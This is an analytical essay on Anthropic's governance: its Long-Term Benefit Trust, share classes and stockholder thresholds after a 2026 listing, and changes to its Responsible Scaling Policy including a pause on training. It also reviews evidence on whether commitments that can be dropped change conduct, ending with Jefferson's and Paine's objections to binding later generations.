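The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which is worth almost nothing as an investment but carries the right to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, then two, and then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. It also gets advance notice of certain major decisions.

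Five trustees cast the trust's votes. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen new ones themselves, to one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about these choices. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said trustees hold no equity in the company.

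Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's has a purpose instead, which matches the company's own, so the trust agreement lets Anthropic and some large, long-standing stockholders enforce it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, worried in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that this might let stockholders subvert the trust. More likely, it lets them sue trustees who break the trust's rules. Even so, the people the trust is supposed to restrain have the right to enforce it, and the public has no equivalent right.

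### The failsafe

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree. This was possible only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees agree.

They call the third "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as people gained experience with the trust and as more powerful technology made commitment more important. They also say Anthropic sees the trust as a "modest experiment".

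A good argument for a failsafe is that trustees who choose their own successors could become foolish or corrupt, and there would be no remedy if nobody could amend the trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter also defend an investor override. But investors may be most convinced that the trustees have gone wrong when the trustees put safety ahead of profit, which is what Anthropic created the trust to do. The failsafe therefore has to be hard enough to use that investors won't invoke it out of greed alone.

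### The 75% and 85% thresholds

Anthropic did not initially publish the numbers. In 2024 Stein-Perlman got the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and quoted the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. There were two ways to approve a change to the trust's rights under the certificate, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust was due to gain the power to elect a majority:

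| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups each approve | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock, and a majority of the votes of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred stock |
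| Or one combined vote | At least 75% of all general votes | At least 85% of all general votes |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock, and Series A is an early round of it. Non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own Class T shares did not count in the combined vote. The percentages were based on all outstanding shares, not on the votes cast.

Anthropic had said publicly that changing the trust without its consent would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman thought this "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate. Until November 2025, bare majorities of three groups, including the founders, would have been enough.

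But the certificate also required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five with three trust-elected directors, that meant four votes, including at least two from the trust's directors. On the later board of seven, with four trust-elected directors, the same rule would require six votes, including at least three from the trust's directors. Stein-Perlman considered this strong protection. He also thought the certificate's other safeguards were consistent with Anthropic "actually trying" to give the trust some independence, though he noted that he was not an expert in corporate law.

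One of those safeguards was weak, because Anthropic had to give the trust only five calendar days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before a comparable change at OpenAI.

Stein-Perlman's main criticism was that the trust agreement was still secret. If the agreement let stockholders change or end the trust without the board, the certificate's protections would matter much less.

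### A slow start

The trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The certificate entitled the trust to elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. The trust did not fill a majority of the seats until much later.

By 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them the trust's. The last of the four went to Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Kreps resigned the next month, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others, and the chief executive, Dario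 Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had the right to elect a majority but were not using it, though no stockholder had overridden them.

The trust has also had vacancies. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By late October he was no longer a trustee, and four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the chair. The others were Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs was appointed in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

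None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Even if an 85% threshold protects the trustees' power, they might not notice a technical danger that management has missed.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it offered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale.

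Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
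| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

Classes T and F consist of a single share each and have different powers. The trust elects four of the seven directors but has no say in general votes. The founders' share decides general votes and the election of the other three directors. According to the filing, Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

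A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders lose the share once there have been fewer than three of them at the company for 90 days. They can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing.

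Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that new share issues don't dilute the 50.1%. Class F therefore keeps its strength as the company raises money, unlike an ordinary supermajority rule.

### How the trust can end

Anthropic was still keeping the rules for ending the trust secret a few days before the filing. On 22 October a Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and said Anthropic had not disclosed its terms. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists both among 33 documents.

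Ordinary stockholders can end the trust with an 85% vote, or the trust can decide to withdraw if the board approves, according to a TechCrunch article summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

That fits what people had worked out earlier. loops found nothing in the September 2026 certificate that let stockholders override the trust. The certificate required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. He concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement. Delaware law makes this likely, since stockholders can't amend a certificate unless the directors propose it, but a separate trust agreement can let stockholders act without the board.

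The second way out may be the easier one. The trustees would need the board's approval to withdraw, but they elect most of the board. Like the wife in Parfit's example, they protect the commitment only as long as they refuse to give it up. Their one-year terms add to the risk, because three new trustees could change the trust's character within a year or so. But Anthropic can't appoint those trustees, and they would hold no equity, so they would gain nothing from a higher share price.

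凤凰网 does not say whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the 85% vote. The summary also mentions the vote while explaining what happens after the founders give up control, so different terms might apply until then. The old certificate's separate test for preferred stock does not help answer these questions, because preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists.

### Who can reach 85%, and who can block it?

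The table compares the two possibilities, assuming that the 85% is a share of all outstanding votes, as it was in the 2024 certificate.

| | If Class F counts | If only Class A counts |
|---|---|---|
| Class A support needed if the founders' share votes yes | About 70% | 85% |
| Result if the founders' share votes no and all of Class A votes yes | Fails, with 49.9% | Passes |
| Class A opposition needed to block it | Just over 30% | Just over 15% |
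| Result if a fifth of Class A does not vote | Needs the founders' share and about 87% of the Class A votes cast | Cannot pass |

If Class F counts, the founders contribute 50.1 points and need another 34.9 of Class A's 49.9, or about 70%. Abolishing the trust would then require the agreement of both the founders and most of the other investors.

If Class F does not count, the founders' power depends on their Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owned about 240 million of these, or 1.68 billion in total. To block an 85% vote on their own, they would need more than 15% of Class A, so there would have to be fewer than 11.2 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion Class A and Class N shares altogether. Whether the founders could block the vote therefore depends on how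 many of these are Class N. As business partners sell their Class N shares to outsiders, the shares turn into Class A and the founders' percentage falls.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did so, they would have about 336 million shares left, or 3% of 11.2 billion, and could no longer block the vote by themselves. But founders don't always give up the votes when they give shares away. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

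Investors who don't vote make the trust safer in either case, and many small investors never return their ballots. A campaign to abolish the trust would have to persuade big funds and get many uninterested investors to vote.

An even split among the founders would make the trust harder to abolish. Seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone doesn't vote, but a tie is possible with six. If three wanted to end the trust and three didn't, the Class F votes would follow the Class A split, so the proposal would need 85% of Class A even if Class F counted.

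### The seat that employees can decide

One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report.

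The founders' share elects three of the seven directors. If the designated director sides with those three, they can outvote the trust's other directors four to three. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The committee and employees can only partly override the trust. They can reject its nominee, but the reported rule doesn't let them install their own. They have more power over removal. If the designated director gradually comes to agree with management on everything and the trustees try to replace that director, the committee can object and the employees can keep the director in place. The trustees can replace any of their other three directors without this check. The trust's majority is therefore secure only if it chooses the designated director well the first time.

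凤凰网 compares the employee vote with the staff revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI, and suggests that Anthropic has written a similar power into its rules. A formal vote has some advantages over a threat of mass resignation, because it settles one seat without destroying the company and lets employees support the trust as well as resist it. Staff who joined because of the mission might vote to support it.

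They also have money at stake, since many own stock that would gain value if the company earned more. Their Class E shares disappear if they leave to work for a rival, so an employee who resigned in protest and joined a competitor would lose their vote. This rule protects Anthropic from interference by competitors, but it also removes from the vote some of the people most likely to object.

### What would it take to drop public benefit status?

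Anthropic would still be a PBC if the trust ended, and it could in principle give up PBC status while keeping the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, the directors would have to propose giving up PBC status, and the founders' 50.1% would then be enough to approve it.

Neither KSL nor 凤凰网 reports a higher threshold for dropping PBC status. Anthropic's certificate could set one or give another class of shares a veto. Popular AI describes the employees' Class E shares as voting on "specified protections", which might include a vote on dropping PBC status. KSL adds that directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the Class T share passed to someone with no duty to the mission.

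If nothing in the certificate changes the default, the route would look like this:

1. Four of the seven directors vote to propose the change. These could be the three whom the founders elect and the designated director.
2. A majority of the founders, which means four people if all seven remain, votes the Class F share in favour.

Neither step needs the trustees or any outside investor. The other three trust-elected directors could object but couldn't stop either one. The trustees could try to remove the designated director, but the employees might make the final decision. The trust would probably have some warning, though, and because Anthropic is now a listed company, it couldn't make the change in secret the way xAI did.

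Anthropic has already changed the wording of its mission once. Willison (2026) found that its earliest certificate, from 2021, committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is probably harmless and may suit the company's concern with safety better, but it is no easier to measure.

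Anthropic reports on its mission more often than Delaware requires. Anthropic (2026) says it will publish a Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 report ends with a commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The commentary lets the trustees speak publicly, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the trustees have disagreed with management in private, or who gave way.

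### Are the founders guarding the mission or keeping a way out?

Anthropic justifies the Class F share in its filing by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted from Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). The founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. Investors can't use general votes to replace the three directors the founders elect or to force through a merger the founders oppose. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, so those who bought shares had notice.

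The pledges to give away 80% of their equity make this reading more plausible, but not by as much as it might seem. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. A founder who gave away 80% would keep over $4 billion. If the share price doubled, that founder would gain another $4 billion personally and have another $17 billion to give to good causes. A generous person may find the extra money for good causes harder to resist than the personal gain.

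The founders can't abolish the trust without broad support from investors or the agreement of the trustees. The criticism that they announced a commitment but kept the means to undo it is therefore wrong about the trust, but it is much closer to the truth about Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the default rule, the founders hold all the stockholder votes needed to end that status, and they need the support of only one director beyond those they elect.

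The founders' share also protects the trust less than its size suggests. Even without Class F, investors would have needed 85% to abolish the trust, and a little over 15% could have stopped them. Class F mainly affects other stockholder votes, where the founders would otherwise have had to win over other investors. On balance, the listing left the trust somewhat safer from investors and gave the founders much more power over the rest of the company.

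The founders' power could become more concentrated over time. While all seven remain, four must agree on how to use the Class F share. If four leave, two of the remaining three can direct 50.1% of the votes. All seven helped build the company and face the same commercial pressures, so persuading several of them is easier than persuading the same number of unconnected people.

The trust will remain after the founders' share is gone, because Class T has no expiry date. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors won't be able to replace all of their own directors at once. The trustees will still elect the majority of directors, and investors will elect the rest. Any vote to abolish the trust will depend on Class A holders, most of whom will have bought their shares for the financial return.

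## Do commitments that can be dropped still change conduct?

Nobody is known to have tried to abolish Anthropic's trust, so its record can't show how well it restrains the company. Other commitments have longer records. Some changed people's decisions, some made a reversal slower or more public without preventing it, and some seem to have changed nothing. The cleanest evidence comes from studies of savers and smokers, because researchers randomly chose who was offered the chance to commit.

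### Savers and smokers

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a locked savings account with 1,777 current and former customers of a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers who opened one chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money before reaching it, except in an emergency. They could stop making deposits at any time, and the account paid no extra interest. Of those offered the account, 28% accepted.

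After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including people who refused it, than in the control group. The difference was only about 411 pesos ($8) a person. A third group heard a similar talk about saving but could not open the account. Its savings also rose somewhat, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the talk may explain part of the effect.

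In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered some of 2,000 Filipino smokers a contract to deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed would lose the money to charity. Only 11% signed. Smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months.

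The three-point effect looks small because it is an average over everyone who got the offer, and most of them refused it. If the offer affected only those who signed, about 27 of every 100 signers quit smoking because of the contract. About two thirds of the signers still failed.

A looser commitment sometimes works better. In *Loose Knots* (2014), Karlan and Leigh Linden compared two savings schemes across 136 Ugandan primary schools. One scheme returned pupils' savings as vouchers for school supplies, and the other returned them as cash, which was meant for supplies but could be spent on anything. The researchers assigned whole schools to a scheme, and pupils chose whether to deposit anything. Pupils saved more under the cash scheme, and their test scores rose by a modest 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect from the vouchers, probably because the restriction discouraged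 saving.

A commitment can also be too weak. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered about half of 913 people in the Philippines a contract to save in regular instalments, with a penalty for defaulting that they chose themselves. About 27% accepted. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55% of those who signed defaulted. Most had picked the smallest penalty available, and John thinks it was too small to overcome their temptation to spend. People are evidently poor at judging how much restraint they need, and the same may be true of founders.

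These trials show that a commitment people can drop sometimes changes what they do. They are weaker evidence about companies, because a bank held the money in all four trials, whereas many companies control their own commitments and can rewrite them. Savers who give up also bear the loss themselves, unlike directors who drop a mission.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement committing its members to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as stockholders. In 1997 the group had said that a company's main duty was to its stockholders. 181 chief executives signed the new statement, which had no means of enforcement.

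The Harvard legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said their boards had not approved it. A chief executive who meant to change how the company treated its workers would normally have asked the board first.

Two years later, Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed the governance documents of more than 100 signatories. Many companies had revised their guidelines since signing, but most still put stockholders first, and they still paid directors in ways that rewarded a higher share price. When stockholders formally proposed that signatories implement the statement, none of the companies accepted that the statement required them to change anything.

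Some companies replied that they already looked after everyone the statement mentioned. They may have been sincere, but in that case the statement only described their existing conduct.

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared signatories with other companies in their industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and had paid more in penalties. Companies with poor records have more reason to want good publicity, and very large companies attract more inspections, so the difference doesn't show that signing made the companies worse. But it does undermine the idea that a signature identified the better-behaved companies.

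The Roundtable statement is the strongest evidence among the corporate examples here that a commitment can have no effect on conduct. Signing it required no sacrifice, and it set no target and gave nobody the power to complain. Findings about it may not apply to a charter clause, because removing one takes a vote.

### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

Researchers know more about how public benefit corporations (PBCs) raise money than about whether they do more good. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that nearly 300 PBCs attracted venture capital between 2013 and 2019. The investors may have valued the companies' missions, or expected those missions to cost very little.

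Reporting is easier to measure, and early compliance was poor. In 2015 the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray looked for the public reports that many states require of benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he examined had complied. Most were small, and some may not have known about the requirement. But without a report on a company's public benefit, outsiders can't tell whether the legal status affects anything else.

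Commitments may have real costs for companies. Simon Parker and colleagues (2019) followed 249 North American companies certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that scores firms on their social and environmental performance, and found that their growth slowed for a while after certification, possibly because they had to divert staff and money to meet the standard. However, B Lab certification requires a minimum score, while a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) does not have to reach one.

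Selection is a problem for all of this research. Founders who choose to be a PBC probably cared about the public already, so their company may treat people well for that reason and not because of its legal status. In other areas, researchers get around this by comparing companies where a stockholder proposal barely passed with companies where it barely failed, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. That won't work when 99% of voting stockholders approve the change, as they did at Veeva.

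Comparing the same company before and after it commits is better than comparing it with a different company, but it doesn't by itself show that the commitment changed the company's conduct. A company may adopt a mission because its leaders have just become more idealistic, in which case its conduct would have improved without any change to the charter. So the evidence on public benefit corporations doesn't establish whether that status ever changes decisions.

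### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to help people recognise AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

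Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average score was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

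A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and one that protected its weights but kept quiet would score the same as one that did nothing. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge changed conduct either, because OpenAI was already testing its models before 2023. The scores would be better evidence if the researchers had also scored the same companies for the year before the pledge, or similar companies that never signed.

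Still, companies did worst on the commitment that was hardest for outsiders to check, which suggests that a pledge probably affects visible behaviour more than hidden behaviour. With AI, much of the dangerous behaviour is hidden.

### Google and weapons

Google has a long history of dropping principles that nobody could enforce. ABC News reports that the company featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, and that critics have accused it of abandoning the motto. Google made a more specific promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. It said it would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

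That October, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. The second reason makes the case less clear, since Google might have lost anyway. Still, this is one of the few times a large technology company has named a voluntary principle as a reason for giving up a specific piece of business.

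The commitment's effect on Google's conduct weakened well before the company changed the text. In December 2022, Google won a share of the Pentagon's replacement contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025, it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

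Google's pledge lasted nearly seven years and may have changed one large decision. It also made the reversal public, because reporters could compare the new page with the old one and noticed the deletion the same day. If Google had never written the list, it could have moved into military work without having to explain itself. But in 2025 the pledge could do no more than make Google explain the change, because the employees whose protest had led to the pledge had no vote on its removal.

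### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The promise did not depend on what other companies did, although later versions let Anthropic relax the safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without similar protections.

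The table, based mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the changes that matter most here.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It keeps the promise, but makes the tests and safeguards less specific |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
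| 2.2 | May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It ends the unconditional promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It makes clear that it is still free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | It revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
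| 3.4 | July 2026 | It revises the threshold for automated AI research |

The early versions of Anthropic's policy affected what employees did. Version 1.0 required a round of testing every three months. Anthropic later complained that this forced its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly, which shows that they were following the rule. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also introduced the stricter protections the policy called for, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

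The policy also exposed small failures. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the testing interval to six months. One can see this as learning from experience or as moving the deadline after missing it. Outsiders could at least debate which it was, because Anthropic had published both the rule and the breach.

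Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic (2026) announced it. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safety standards are in the second category. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has published its own safety goals in a roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

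Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses is a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

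The argument has some force, because a pause by one company might reduce the danger very little and could conceivably increase it. But Anthropic made the promise in 2023 even though it had rivals then too. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it ever had to keep it.

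The timing doesn't help Anthropic's case. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company had said it was increasingly hard to be confident that its models had not crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, but the old commitments were getting closer to imposing a real burden. That is when a company that wants to escape its commitments would be expected to act, but also when a company that had made an honest mistake would be most likely to notice it.

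### Who had relied on the promise?

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. The same discussion quotes an acknowledgement that it had been easy to get this impression, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

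Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. On Scanlon's account of promising, the fine print would not be a full defence if employees had encouraged people to expect more than it guaranteed.

The revision procedure was weak compared with the rules protecting Anthropic's trust. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

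Anthropic's policy did more to publicise the company's reversal than to delay it. Anthropic had to publish the new text and explain what it had changed and why, and critics could quote the exact earlier promise. xAI gave the public none of that when it dropped its benefit status.

Anthropic's promise may also have affected other companies. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after the first RSP, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes this sort of imitation to a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt a responsible practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Governments were also asking for such policies, so it's hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. If Anthropic did influence its rivals, its retreat from the promise may lead them to retreat too.

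### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 replaces the old pause with commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic finds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
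| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply if even one close competitor couldn't make a strong safety argument. One promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, and the other only if every competitor can make such an argument. Yet Anthropic would be most tempted to cut corners in a close race against a careless rival. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table leaves out, but that is not a commitment to pause.

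In trade law terms, the policy has an escape clause, and Anthropic also decides, without an outside judge, whether its conditions hold. To do so, it would need to know how advanced and how safe its rivals' unreleased models are, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it must say publicly that it is doing so. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. If each company may relax its commitments when another does, one company's lapse could release the rest from theirs in turn.

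Conditional promises can also help when a company is afraid of being the only careful one. It can safely promise to be careful if the others are, and if enough companies promise the same, they may all keep to it. This works only if they can check on each other. Anthropic says this in its policy and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

### The pause that no rule required

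In November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. The policy counts the threshold as met if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal pace, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's listing documents, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and not on existing ones.

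Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. On 8 July it had revised the threshold to make clear that AI speeding up research would not count as crossing it if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, just short of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. With a margin that small, the exact definition, which Anthropic writes, matters a great deal.

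The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. In the same situation, the new policy mainly commits the company to security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. Amodei wrote later that month that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would soon catch up.

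On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay anyway. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

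In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. The delay is evidence against that reading. It also shows that a company can pause without having promised to, which makes it harder to attribute any caution Anthropic showed under its old promise to the promise itself.

Written commitments may still have influenced the delay. Anthropic spent the time on security and alignment, which its policy says it will work on once it reaches the threshold. Setting public goals does seem to lead Anthropic to do the work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as participants in its public bug bounty could. It reported meeting the goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result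 itself, and it had been moderately confident of success from the start.

How much the delay hurt Anthropic is unclear. Six weeks could matter in a close race, as Amodei argued, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought a more secure company was worth more, or they may have been reacting to something else. Outsiders also can't check the length of the delay unless they know when training would otherwise have begun.

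Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Outsiders could measure compliance more easily if they knew when training ended. He proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer badly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerously capable ones, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total.

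Anthropic describes the waiting period as an experiment. The July version of its policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, so Anthropic could end the experiment without amending the policy.

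## Should founders be able to bind their successors?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its leaders came to think the promise was a mistake. If the promise had been unchangeable, whoever ran the company in 2040 would have had to keep it even if it no longer made sense. The dead-hand objection is that people of the past should not control those who come after them, and it is the main reason for founders to leave their successors a way out.

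### The earth belongs to the living

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not damage it. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that laws, constitutions and public debts should lapse after that time.

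Thomas Paine similarly attacked "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" in *Rights of Man* (1791). He was answering Edmund Burke, who had argued that Parliament bound the English people for ever when it settled the crown in 1688.

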